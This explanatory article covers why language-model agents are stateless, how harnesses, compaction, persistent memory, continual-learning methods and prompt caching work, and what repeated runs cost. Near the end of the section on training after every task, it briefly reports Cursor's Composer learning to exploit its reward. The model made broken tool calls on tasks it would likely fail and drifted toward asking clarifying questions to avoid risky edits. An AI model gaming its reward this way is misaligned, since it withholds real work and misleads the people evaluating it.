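# Stateless language-model agents: why repeated tasks cost the same, and how memory can be added without retraining

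## What does it mean for an agent to be stateless?

A language-model agent is a program that gives a task to a large language model and lets the model work through it in steps, such as running commands and reading files. Coding assistants like OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are well-known examples. People also use agents for recurring office work. OpenAI, for example, suggests using them for a review every Friday or to clean up a weekly data export. An agent is stateless if it starts each attempt at a task with nothing from its earlier attempts. Agents are stateless unless somebody adds a memory, so the fiftieth weekly report takes about as much work as the first.

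### A single call

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for computing with them. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. The model reads text as tokens, units of about a short word, and providers charge by the token. It uses the weights and the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

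A call to a language model draws its output y from a distribution p(y | x, θ), which depends only on the input text x and the model's weights θ. Two calls with the same x draw from the same distribution, however much time passes between them and whatever the model has written in the meantime, as long as the provider has not changed the weights. In *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, the programmer crowecawcaw calls a model "a pure function" from text to text, which is accurate except that the output is sampled at random. Crowecawcaw reached this description by asking how a provider keeps so many conversations alive at once. The provider doesn't have to, because everything specific to a conversation arrives with each call, so any copy of the model can serve any caller.

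A chatbot seems to remember what its user wrote ten minutes ago because the software around the model resends the whole conversation with every message. Developers who call Anthropic's models from their own programs normally resend the conversation themselves, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. They can also insert earlier replies that the model never gave, and it will continue from those as it would from its own.

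All this text must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens that one call can handle, input and output together. *Stateful Agents* (2025), an essay by Letta, a company that sells memory software for agents, starts its argument from this limit and notes that a model can draw only on its weights and its context window.

### From calls to an agent

A model call produces only text, so another program, usually called the harness, has to act on that text to get work done. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the harness provides the tools and manages the context that the model sees.

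In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains how one such harness works, using the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool definitions, a note on the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the request. The model then outputs either a message to the user or a request for a tool, in this case a shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command, so the harness runs it, appends both the request and the result to the prompt, and calls the model again with the whole longer text. This repeats until the model's output contains no tool request, only something like a message that the diagram is in place.

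Each prompt in the loop therefore begins with an exact copy of the one before. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user, and each call makes the prompt longer. The harness keeps this growing record, while the model retains nothing between calls. So an agent remembers only what its harness saves and later puts back into a prompt.

### Calls, sessions and agents

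"Stateless" can describe a model call or an agent, and an agent that makes stateless calls is not necessarily stateless itself. Codex, for instance, sends strictly stateless requests, each containing the full history. Bolin says this keeps things simple for whoever runs the model and suits customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. Within a conversation, though, Codex still uses what it did earlier.

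Providers can also store the conversation history. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", but it also offers stored conversations, so that a program can send only the new message and a reference to the old ones. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default and puts no such limit on conversation objects. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Although the provider now stores the history, the model still needs the earlier text on every call. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input, even when the developer did not resend them. A "stateful" interface therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent will do next week's task any better.

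A session is a stretch of work in which each call's prompt includes the history of the earlier calls. An agent that read the README on its second call still has it in the prompt on its fortieth. A session may contain one run, meaning one attempt at one task, or several. If the user asks for another diagram in the same conversation, the prompt still includes the full history of the earlier job. Each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier conversations. Claude Code saves those conversations to the user's disk and lets the user reopen any of them, but they have no effect on a new session unless something puts them into its prompt.

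An agent carries information across sessions only through persistent memory, which is text or data that its harness stores outside the model's weights and supplies to later runs.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026), a test of whether AI systems improve with experience, defines the distinction formally. Let xₜ be the t-th problem in a series and Hₜ₋₁ the history of earlier problems and the scores the system received on them. A stateless system responds according to π(xₜ), and a stateful one according to π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁). Without the history term, a system cannot improve from one problem to the next, however capable it is. Any mechanism that supplies the history counts as state under this definition, whether it is a session that keeps growing or a notebook that the agent consults.

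Letta defines a stateful agent more strictly. Besides having access to a message history, the agent must have a lasting identity and keep turning its interactions into memories that change its later behaviour. Letta sells software that does this, so its definition is unsurprising. The looser definition is better for explaining why a repeated task costs what it does, because all that matters there is whether anything from the earlier run reaches the later one.

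### Where experience can live

In a talk on the same benchmark, Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, names the places where a language-model system could carry learning forward.

| Place | What it keeps | When the content disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What training put there, and nothing from the agent's own runs, since the provider freezes the weights before release | Not in ordinary use; the provider replaces the model |
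| Context window | The requests, tool calls and results of the current session | When the session ends, or when the window fills up and older text has to go |
| External store, such as notes or a database | Whatever the agent, its harness or a person writes down | When somebody deletes or overwrites it |

Agents do nearly all their learning on the job in the middle row, which is also the most easily lost. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a design for agent software by researchers at Snap, treats it as a basic defect of language models that everything specific to a session is lost when the session ends or fills its context window.

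An external store lasts longer, but a file on disk affects a model's output only when some of its text enters the context window, so everything the agent recalls takes up room that the current task could have used. Claude Code, for example, loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own index of notes when a session starts, and opens the detailed notes only on demand. Stored notes can also become false without being edited, for example when a database's owner renames a table that a note describes.

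Changing an agent's weights during use would let it retain information without reloading it into the context window. Asawa favours research in that direction, but presents it as a hypothesis about how to train future models. The agents on sale do not change their weights during use.

### Compaction

Long tasks can fill the context window, and the standard remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. Codex compacts when the number of tokens passes a threshold. In an early version, the user had to type a command, and the model then wrote an ordinary summary that the harness used as the new start of the prompt. Codex now calls a dedicated OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list of items to replace the old input. One of them is an encrypted block that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the original conversation. Anthropic's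 *Compaction overview* gives another reason to compact, which is that a model's responses get worse as a conversation grows.

Summaries always lose some information. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's summaries keep the user's requests and key code snippets but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Crowecawcaw had a worse experience, with summaries that left out the original prompt, the constraints on the work and the contents of files the agent was editing, so the agent had to read those files again.

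Compaction leaves an agent with a summary of its past, but the summary only helps the current session continue, and a new session starts without it. The same summary would become persistent memory if somebody saved it to a file and had the harness load that file in a later session.

### The same report, two weeks running

Suppose a retailer keeps a database of product reviews and wants a page every Monday showing, for each product group, the number of reviews from verified buyers and the average price of the reviewed items. Like real databases, this one is awkward to use, and the example takes its quirks from a task in Continual Learning Bench. Tables have names like g2_reviews, a column named vrf marks verified buyers, and prices are in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other groups.

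On the first Monday the prompt contains the request and a tool for querying the database, but nothing about the database itself. The agent asks for a list of tables. It can't tell from the names which group is which, so it prints a few rows from one table after another. It works out that vrf probably means verified and checks the values. In its first version of the report, the average electronic gadget costs 4,999 while everything else costs about 30. It looks at the raw prices, realises they are in cents, divides by a hundred, reruns the query and writes the page. If this took twelve calls, two or three would have been enough with these facts in the prompt from the start. Crowecawcaw makes the same observation about coding agents, which spend their first minutes opening files one by one because the model lacks the text, not because it needs time to think.

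Then the run ends and the harness drops the context. The finished page has the right averages but leaves out the detail about cents and which table holds which group.

On the second Monday, the database has one more week of rows, and the prompt is otherwise the same as the week before. The agent again lists the tables, prints a few rows from one after another, and works through the vrf column and the prices. Because of the random draw, it may take a somewhat different route, and it may not catch the mistake about cents this time. A stateless agent therefore repeats the risk of error along with the work. Perhaps three lines of text would have spared it both, by stating which table is which group, what vrf means, and that electronics prices are in cents.

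Whether the second Monday goes like this depends on how the retailer sets up the schedule. In Claude Code's desktop app, a local scheduled task starts a fresh session each time it runs, according to Anthropic. OpenAI's *Automations* describes two options for Codex. Each run of a standalone automation is independent, while a thread automation continues the same conversation every time. In the thread, the second report starts with the first Monday's queries already in the prompt, so the agent can go straight to the one that worked. But the thread gets longer every week until it is compacted, and the compacted version may or may not keep the line about cents.

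An agent can also keep information between runs by accident. If it saved its final query as a file in the working folder on the first Monday and finds that file on the second, it doesn't have to repeat most of the discovery, even though nobody gave it a memory.

### A default, and a matter of degree

*Memory as Asset* (Pan, Huang and Yang, 2026) describes the early language-model agents ReAct, AutoGPT and BabyAGI as largely stateless. ReAct, a 2023 method that AutoGPT and BabyAGI followed, alternates written reasoning with actions. The behaviour of all three depended on the current prompt and the limited context window, and they could not use what they had learned on one task in another.

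As of late 2026, several products ship with persistent memory. Claude Code writes notes for itself, a feature Anthropic turns on by default for sessions on the user's own computer but mostly not in self-hosted environments. Codex has a comparable feature that users must turn on, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Salesforce has given its agents a collective memory, according to a 3 December report by Dotson (2026), *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory*.

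An agent with this kind of memory still doesn't remember everything. Claude Code's notes stay on one machine, so the same user gets a blank agent on another. The notes cover the user's preferences and corrections, project decisions, and where to find outside information. Claude Code deliberately leaves out what it could work out again from the code, such as file paths or the fix for a bug. On the second Monday, the agent may know that the boss likes short reports and still have to find out about the cents. The notes are plain text files that the user can open and edit, and the model's weights are the same as the week before.

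## Why does finishing a task not change the model?

Finishing a task does not change the model because running a model only reads its weights. To produce a token, the software multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, layer after layer, and writes none of the results back. The retailer's second report could start from a better model only if somebody had run a separate training program in the meantime.

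### What training needs

Training measures how badly the model does on some examples, using a loss function L. It then works out how L would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L is the list of those slopes, one per weight, and η sets the step size. The transcript of a finished run can serve as training data, but it doesn't include a score. A developer could train the model to reproduce the transcript anyway, but the model would then become more likely to repeat whatever it did, including mistakes such as reading cents as dollars.

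Several steps separate a finished task from a changed model, even at the company behind the code editor Cursor, which retrains its coding model, Composer, on customers' use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of user interactions, which software turns into rewards, numbers that score the model's behaviour. The company then adjusts all the weights, runs the new version through its test suites, and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Most providers release a new model only every few months, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

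One finished task is tiny next to that. Cursor's engineers say that even with billions of tokens, the signal is noisy and they need large batches to make progress. In a comic dialogue in *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that learn without retraining, a student proposes training a support agent on the 200 or so tickets it got wrong. The professor replies that the model would overfit almost at once, memorising those tickets and learning nothing general. The retailer, with one report a week, has even fewer examples to train on.

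### Why providers don't train after every task

A provider could still pool all its customers' runs and train on them every night. Most don't, for both technical and non-technical reasons.

Many customers share the same weights. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and a change that training makes for one user reaches all of them. Training the retailer's facts into shared weights would be useless at best for other customers, since a table called g2_reviews means nothing in their databases. Separate weights for each customer would solve this, and a LoRA adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights alone, is a fairly inexpensive way to provide them. Where the model has a large matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, and training changes only the thin matrices B and A. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers,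 while an adapter of rank 8 holds 64,000. Serving software can load such an adapter on top of a shared model. Sharing one set of weights is therefore a choice about cost, since a provider that gave every customer an adapter would have to train, store and test each one.

New training can also damage old skills. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines this problem, catastrophic forgetting, as learning new tasks at the expense of proficiency on old ones. It happens because the model uses the same weights for many skills. The update rule above lowers the loss on the new examples and has no term that preserves performance on other tasks.

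*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translating Kalamang and Manchu, two languages they had not seen in training, into English. The models studied one language and then the other. Ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, caused catastrophic forgetting in at least one of the languages. In at least one, the fine-tuned model also did worse than a model that only had the study material in its prompt.

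*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) lists partial remedies for forgetting: penalizing changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, replaying old examples alongside new ones, and using adapters, which learn less than full fine-tuning but also forget less. None of them eliminates forgetting, which is the clearest technical limit on training after every task.

Most finished tasks are also never reliably checked for correctness. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) notes that ordinary work produces some signals: the customer accepts the solution, a colleague edits the draft before sending it, or a document passes a compliance check. But people often approve work that is wrong, as a manager would if they overlooked the cents in the retailer's report.

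Kongsilp measured how such thanks affect a model. Two small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly in a simulated online shop. Each night, Kongsilp trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the model judged its own work, it improved and then got worse. Kongsilp then built a separate model to judge attempts by the customer's reactions. One version mistook polite resignation for success, and performance collapsed in three of its five trials after the first night's training. A stricter version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five trials performed about as well as trials trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of self-judging, apparently because there were too few clean training examples.

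In a second test, on a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had done the job. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week trials in the shop, trials with a larger share of failures among the lessons tended to end with worse results (a rank correlation of −0.81). These tests used very small models and simulated customers, and a larger model might judge its own work better. But no reader can recover from a customer's reaction something the customer never knew. The problem is smaller where the result is easy to test, as it often is for code. Elsewhere, someone has to spend time judging the result.

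Privacy is another obstacle, because training can leave traces of its data in the weights. If everyone uses those weights, one customer's details could turn up in another's answer. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) draws on research into agents that memorise data after release, ways to delete data from a trained model, and user-level differential privacy, which limits how far any one person's data can influence training. Deleting data from a notes file is much easier, since the owner can just remove a line.

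Policy can also prevent training, since OpenAI can't train on data that its customers forbid it to retain. Kongsilp's small models are suited to training on the user's own device, so the data never leaves it.

Finally, each new version needs testing before release. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent memory, list a fresh evaluation and safety cycle for every update among the costs that many organisations find prohibitive. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but Cursor's experience supports them. The training software discarded examples in which Composer made a tool call with invalid syntax, so the model received no penalty for them and learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. It also drifted towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise code it never wrote. Jackson and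 colleagues noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Cursor has cut such testing to a few hours for a product with one well-defined job.

### Methods that do change the weights after release

Cursor's Tab model is a deployed exception to the frozen model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

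0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore stay silent whenever acceptance is less likely than that. To train it, Cursor uses the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, s the state of the user's code, a the suggestion, R its reward, and π_θ(a | s) the probability that the model makes that suggestion. Each update makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions that came from the current weights, so after every update Cursor has to deploy the new version to users and collect their reactions. In September 2025 this took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

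Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, with smaller gains. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both models learn what programmers in general accept, so neither would retain the fact that one retailer stores some prices in cents. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

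Other methods aim at exactly this kind of specific knowledge. Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, start with an agent that does well when its prompt contains hints, and train it to do equally well without them. A human expert watches the agent, finds its typical mistakes and writes a hint h for each, such as a reminder to remove duplicate institutions from a list. The model with the hint in its prompt then acts as teacher to a copy without the hint, and training pushes the copy towards

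π_θ₂(a | s) ≈ π_θ₁(a | s, h(s))

The right side is the old model with the hint, and the left side is the new model without it. The new weights are the old ones plus a LoRA adapter, and each further round of hints adds another adapter. Training keeps each section of the initial hints one time in ten so that the model continues to use its prompt.

After three rounds, an agent based on Meta's Llama 3 made fewer mistakes on question-answering tasks than agents whose prompts contained only the hints for the right kind of task. The test questions came from the same 100 templates as the training questions, so the result applies to recurring tasks like the retailer's. But a human expert had to find the mistakes and write the hints in every round.

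In SEAL, a 2025 method by Zweiger and colleagues, the model reads a passage and writes its own training texts from it, with no human writer. A copy of the model trains on these texts, and reinforcement learning rewards the texts that improve the copy. Behrouz and colleagues tested SEAL on questions about a passage that the model could no longer see. Without training on the passage, the model answered 31.9% correctly. Training directly on the passage raised this only to 33.4%, while SEAL reached 46.7%. When the model had to learn 200 passages together, direct training gained almost nothing (32.0%) and SEAL fell to 43.2%. Training on a text therefore doesn't reliably teach a model the facts in it, and one training pass on the line about cents would probably not teach the model much about cents.

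Test-time training adjusts a model's weights using the examples in a single problem, just before the model answers it, and usually discards the adjustment afterwards. In the same paper, it solved 10% of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 72.5% for SEAL. The set had only eight puzzles and the model had about a billion weights, so these results are weak evidence about larger systems.

Behrouz and colleagues' own method is the "sleep phase" that Google Research's *The sleep framework* announced on 27 October 2026. A version of their paper had been public since September 2025. It divides the model into blocks that update at different rates, and a fast block soon overwrites what it holds. Before that happens, the procedure adds a small set of fresh weights to a slower block and trains only those, until the enlarged model behaves like the model before the update. The older weights stay fixed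 during this step, which is how the method limits forgetting. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts, and the procedure tries each one on a copy and rewards those that improve it. (Anthropic uses the same word for something else, a pass over an agent's notes that leaves the weights alone.)

On the passage questions, the best version scored 48.9% for one passage and 46.2% for 200, which are modest gains over SEAL. In the test with two languages, it also kept most of what it had learned. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and the experiments cover translation, classification, mathematics and question answering. The experiments don't show an agent getting better at a job it repeats.

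Some designs change part of the model during use. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans + MIRAS*, present an architecture that updates its core memory as it runs. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, periodically turn the recent context into "fast weights" and then clear the stored context. Their main concern is the computing resources that very long contexts require.

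In November 2026, Fan and colleagues published *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, which describes a way to change a model's weights without gradients. They gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, the means to run itself, and its answers to mathematics problems, which someone had to grade first. Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* that the model found an internal direction separating its finished answers from those that ran out of tokens, weakened that direction, and then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 new problems. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may one day cite the work as a major turning point.

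Asawa and colleagues left weight-updating methods out of the first release of Continual Learning Bench, partly for lack of GPUs and partly because few of the methods seemed ready for realistic tasks.

### How behaviour can change while the weights stay fixed

The training target in *Memento No More* can also be read as an argument for leaving the weights alone. Its right side is the old model's behaviour with a hint in its prompt, so the old weights could already do everything the training was meant to teach. Training removes the need to supply the hint every time. Alakuijala and colleagues consider this worthwhile because long prompts cost more and performance drops when a prompt holds every hint for every kind of task. If a system could find the right hint when it was needed, training would lose much of that advantage.

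*Memento-Skills* writes this down as a formula. Take an agent whose model never changes and give it a memory Mₜ, a collection of entries that grows over time. Its behaviour is then

π^μ(a | s, Mₜ) = Σ_{c ∈ Mₜ} μ(c | s, Mₜ) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

In this formula, s is the agent's situation, a is a possible action, and c is one entry in the memory. The retrieval policy μ gives the probability of picking entry c in situation s. The last factor, p_LLM(a | s, c), is the probability that the frozen model takes action a given that situation and entry. The sum runs over all the entries, so the agent's overall policy π^μ is an average of the model's action probabilities with each entry, weighted by the probability of retrieving it. Only p_LLM depends on the language model's weights. Adding an entry, rewriting one or changing how the system searches changes π^μ but not p_LLM.

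As an invented example, suppose the retailer's model divides the electronics prices by a hundred 95% of the time if it has read the note about cents, and 40% of the time if it has read an irrelevant note about the manager's taste in fonts. If the memory holds only those two notes and the system retrieves the right one nine times out of ten, the chance of a correct price is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 90%. If the search finds the right note only one time in five, the chance drops to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 51%, even though the weights are the same. *Memento-Skills* gives another example of a poor search, in which a refund request retrieves a case about password resets because the two texts look similar.

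This is the same idea as the stateful system π(xₜ, Hₜ₋₁) in Continual Learning Bench, but with a memory and an explicit rule for searching it in place of the history. Real agents often retrieve several notes at once, in which case c stands for all of them. The search rule can also have its own weights. *Memento-Skills* trains a separate retrieval model to predict which entry will lead to success, while the language model's weights stay the same.

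*Memento-Skills* uses an earlier theorem to show that, under certain conditions such as bounded rewards, repeated rounds of acting and updating converge to the best possible retrieval policy. This improves retrieval but not the model's own ability. The chance of a right action is a weighted average over the entries that could be retrieved, so it can't exceed the chance with the single most helpful entry in the prompt. In the invented example, that ceiling is 95%. For a task that the model fails with any entry, the ceiling is close to zero, and only changing the model's weights would raise it.

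A banking benchmark used by Tablan and colleagues gives a rough idea of where such a ceiling can lie. An agent has to serve simulated customers under rules scattered over about 700 policy documents. In the best published results, models that had to search for the rules themselves solved around 25% of tasks on a single attempt. When the benchmark put the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models still solved only about 40%.

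## Why does a repeated task cost as much as the first time?

A stateless agent reads and writes about as many tokens when it repeats a task as it did the first time. The total depends mostly on the number of calls in the run, since each call re-reads the earlier ones.

### The cost of one run

The retailer's first report took twelve calls. Suppose the fixed part of the prompt (the instructions, tool definitions and request) is 10,000 tokens long, and each call adds 500 tokens that the model writes and 1,500 that the database returns. The model reads 10,000 tokens on the first call, 12,000 on the second and 32,000 on the twelfth. Over all twelve calls it reads 252,000 tokens, although the finished transcript is only about 34,000 tokens long. With three calls it would have read 36,000, so a quarter of the calls needs only a seventh of the reading.

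In general, let S be the length of the fixed prompt, g the tokens the model writes per call, o the tokens each tool result adds, and T the number of calls. Call number t reads S + (t − 1)(g + o) tokens. Adding this up over the whole run gives

input = TS + (g + o) · T(T − 1)/2

output = Tg

The first term grows in proportion to the number of calls, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. Real runs are less regular because tool results vary in size and compaction shortens the record.

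The running time has three parts. During prefill, the model processes the input, which the hardware can do for many tokens in parallel. During decoding, it generates the output one token at a time. The rest is spent waiting for tool calls, such as a slow database query.

time = input to process / prefill speed + Tg / decoding speed + tool time

A longer job of 50 calls, with the same illustrative sizes, uses 2.95 million input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. At 50 tokens a second, decoding alone takes 500 seconds. Suppose 30 of those calls gathered information that the agent could have read in a note. The other 20 calls need 580,000 input tokens and 200 seconds of decoding. Skipping 60% of the calls removes 80% of the input because each skipped call would also have lengthened every later prompt. A 1,000-token note would add back 20,000 input tokens over the 20 calls, and writing it would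 take additional tokens and time.

### Discovery and execution

The assumption that 30 calls in 50 are avoidable needs some support. Some calls are for discovery, which finds information that will still be true next time, such as which table holds the electronics. The rest are for execution, which does the work that this week's input requires, such as running the query over the new rows. With memory, an agent can skip only the discovery.

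*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software with tests that check each fix. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the study sorted every round of every run into phases. Setup took 10% of rounds, exploring the code 30%, fixing 34%, validating 17% and closing out 10%. Setup and exploration together took about 40%, which is at best a rough estimate of the share spent on discovery, because some of the fixing was trial and error that also taught the agent something, and some of the exploring concerned a bug that would not recur.

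Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, estimated how much an agent spends on working out what to do by giving it the answer. The experiment ran the model Kimi K3 on five SWE-bench tasks, with twelve versions of the prompt for each task. Each version ran 15 times at each of three levels of thinking effort, for 2,700 runs in all. One version stated the fix and asked the agent only to apply it. It cost between 5% and 19% as much as the full specification, so at least four-fifths of the usual spending went into working out what to do. This saving is an upper limit on what memory could achieve, since notes from earlier tasks rarely contain the answer to a new one. Smékal left that version out of the main analysis because real specifications seldom include the solution.

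The more realistic versions changed the cost less. Cutting a full specification down to a short description of the problem raised spending by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task. Removing the concrete test cases, written in the form "given this, when that happens, then expect this", added 7% to the number of calls, while removing a prose list of success criteria made no measurable difference. That suggests the retailer should write in its note that a price of 4999 in the electronics table means $49.99, rather than warn the agent to be careful with units.

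The effect also depended on the model's reasoning effort. Without the concrete test cases, the agent needed 20.1% more calls at low effort but only 2.1% more at maximum effort. Smékal explains that a model on low effort has to work out what the prompt omits, whereas a model on maximum effort reasons at length anyway. A note may therefore save a smaller share of the cost at higher settings. However, the average run cost 56 cents at maximum effort, compared with 12 cents at low effort, and the dollar gap between the cheapest and most expensive prompts was wider.

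### What prompt caching discounts

Providers already have a remedy for repeated input, called prompt caching. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describe much the same procedure:

1. As the model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate numbers for each token, the key-value states, and refers back to them when it processes later tokens.
2. The states for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin identically have identical states up to the first difference.
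3. The provider saves the states up to a chosen point in the prompt and files them under a fingerprint of the text so far.
4. When another request arrives, the provider looks for the longest saved opening that matches exactly, loads its states, and runs prefill only on the rest.
5. The model then decodes its reply token by token, as it would have without the cache.

Caching works very well within a run because the harness only adds text at the end. In Smékal's runs, 96.3% of the input came from the cache. However, the prompt has to match the cached text exactly from the start. If a harness puts the current time at the top of each prompt, nothing after it can match, and the provider reprocesses the whole prompt every time.

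Current terms differ by provider and model. The multiples in the table are relative to the ordinary input price. The Google figures come from Google Cloud, Google's developer price list and Google's *Context caching*.

| Provider | How long the cache lasts | Writing to it | Reading from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour | 1.25× or 2× | 0.1× on most models, 0.05× on Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.025× on Claude Fable 5.2 |
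| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes or at least 12 hours | 1.25× or 2.5× | 0.1× on most models, 0.05× on GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra |
| Google | As long as the developer sets for an explicit cache, with an hourly storage fee | On Gemini 4 Neon, 1.25× from 12 January 2027 | 0.05× on Gemini 4 Neon, 0.1× on Gemini 3.8 Flash |

Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With the five-minute cache, writes cost $10 per million tokens and reads cost $0.20. The 50-call run writes 108,000 distinct tokens to the cache and reads the other 2.84 million from it. The table below applies these prices to the illustrative runs. Its last column covers the thread automation from the first section, where the second run continues last week's conversation, so it skips the discovery but starts with about 110,000 tokens of history.

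| | 50 calls | 20 calls, fresh start | 20 calls in last week's thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 2,950,000 | 580,000 | 2,580,000 |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Decoding time | 500 s | 200 s | 200 s |
| Cost without caching | $24.60 | $5.04 | $21.04 |
| Cost with caching | $2.65 | $0.99 | $2.37 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 50-call run by about 90% on both the first and second Mondays, so the second report still costs as much as the first.

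By the second Monday, the cache from the first has expired. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, Claude Code requests a one-hour cache lifetime for the main conversation of subscribers within their plan's limits, and a five-minute lifetime for customers who pay by the token. Each use restarts that period, but a week without use is far longer than either lifetime. Even two Claude Code sessions run back to back in the same folder share a cached opening only if the snapshots of the project's version history taken at startup match, so a saved change between them can prevent this. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much computing memory systems use, also notes that caching of shared openings fails across sessions because servers clear out old entries.

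Google's explicit caches are an exception, because the developer can set any lifetime. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, storage costs 50 cents per million tokens per hour until the end of 2026. Storing the 10,000-token fixed prompt from one Monday to the next would cost 84 cents, while processing it again would cost less than one cent. Storage saves money only if requests reuse the prompt at least once every 80 minutes or so.

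Even if the cache lasted the week, it would save the retailer little. The second run can reuse the cache only up to its first difference from the first run, which comes as soon as the model words a query differently or the database returns a new row. In practice, the two runs share only the fixed prompt. On Fable 5.2, reading those 10,000 tokens from the cache instead of writing them to it would save ten cents out of $2.65.

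Caching also doesn't change decoding. Anthropic says that it "has no effect on output token generation", and the reasoning a model does before it acts counts as output. Google, for example, lists the same price for thinking tokens as for other output. With a cached prompt, the model doesn't have to reprocess the text about the tables, but it still has to work out again, at full price and 50 tokens a second, that the electronics prices must be in cents.

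Studies disagree about which part of the cost is largest once input is cached. Bai and colleagues found that cache reads made up the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's cost in every phase of the work because there were so many of them. For Kimi K3, Smékal found that output was only 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Models write different amounts, but prices explain part of the gap. Cache reads would be about half the cost of the illustrative 50-call run at Sonnet 4.5's prices, but about a fifth at Fable 5.2's. Fable 5.2's cache reads cost one two-hundredth of its output price, compared with one-fiftieth for Sonnet 4.5. As cached input gets cheaper, more of the cost of a repeated run comes from writing output and adding new text to the prompt, which caching can't discount. Making fewer calls reduces all of these costs. Across the solved runs in Smékal's experiment, the number of calls and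 the cost correlated at 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

### The same only on average

If the task, environment and model are unchanged, the costs of a stateless agent's first and second runs come from the same distribution, so the second run is as likely to be cheaper as more expensive. Costs vary widely between runs. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of the 500 bugs four times. The most expensive of the four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same bug.

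Smékal's repeated runs of an identical prompt had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If costs follow a log-normal distribution, about two-thirds of the runs of a task that typically costs $1 fall between 75 cents and $1.34. Under the same assumption, the most expensive of four runs should typically cost around 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is consistent with Bai and colleagues' factor of two. Changing the prompt did not make the cost more predictable. The spread in dollars rose with the average cost, so cheaper settings varied less.

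One cheaper second run is therefore weak evidence that a memory system reduces costs. With a spread like Smékal's, a true saving of 20% equals two standard errors only after about 14 runs with the memory and 14 without it.

In Bai and colleagues' data, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. The most expensive attempts included many more repeated views and edits of the same files, so an agent can waste effort on rediscovery even within a single run. The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them could fix than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The researchers think this is probably because a model can't reliably tell when a task is beyond it, and so it keeps exploring and retrying.

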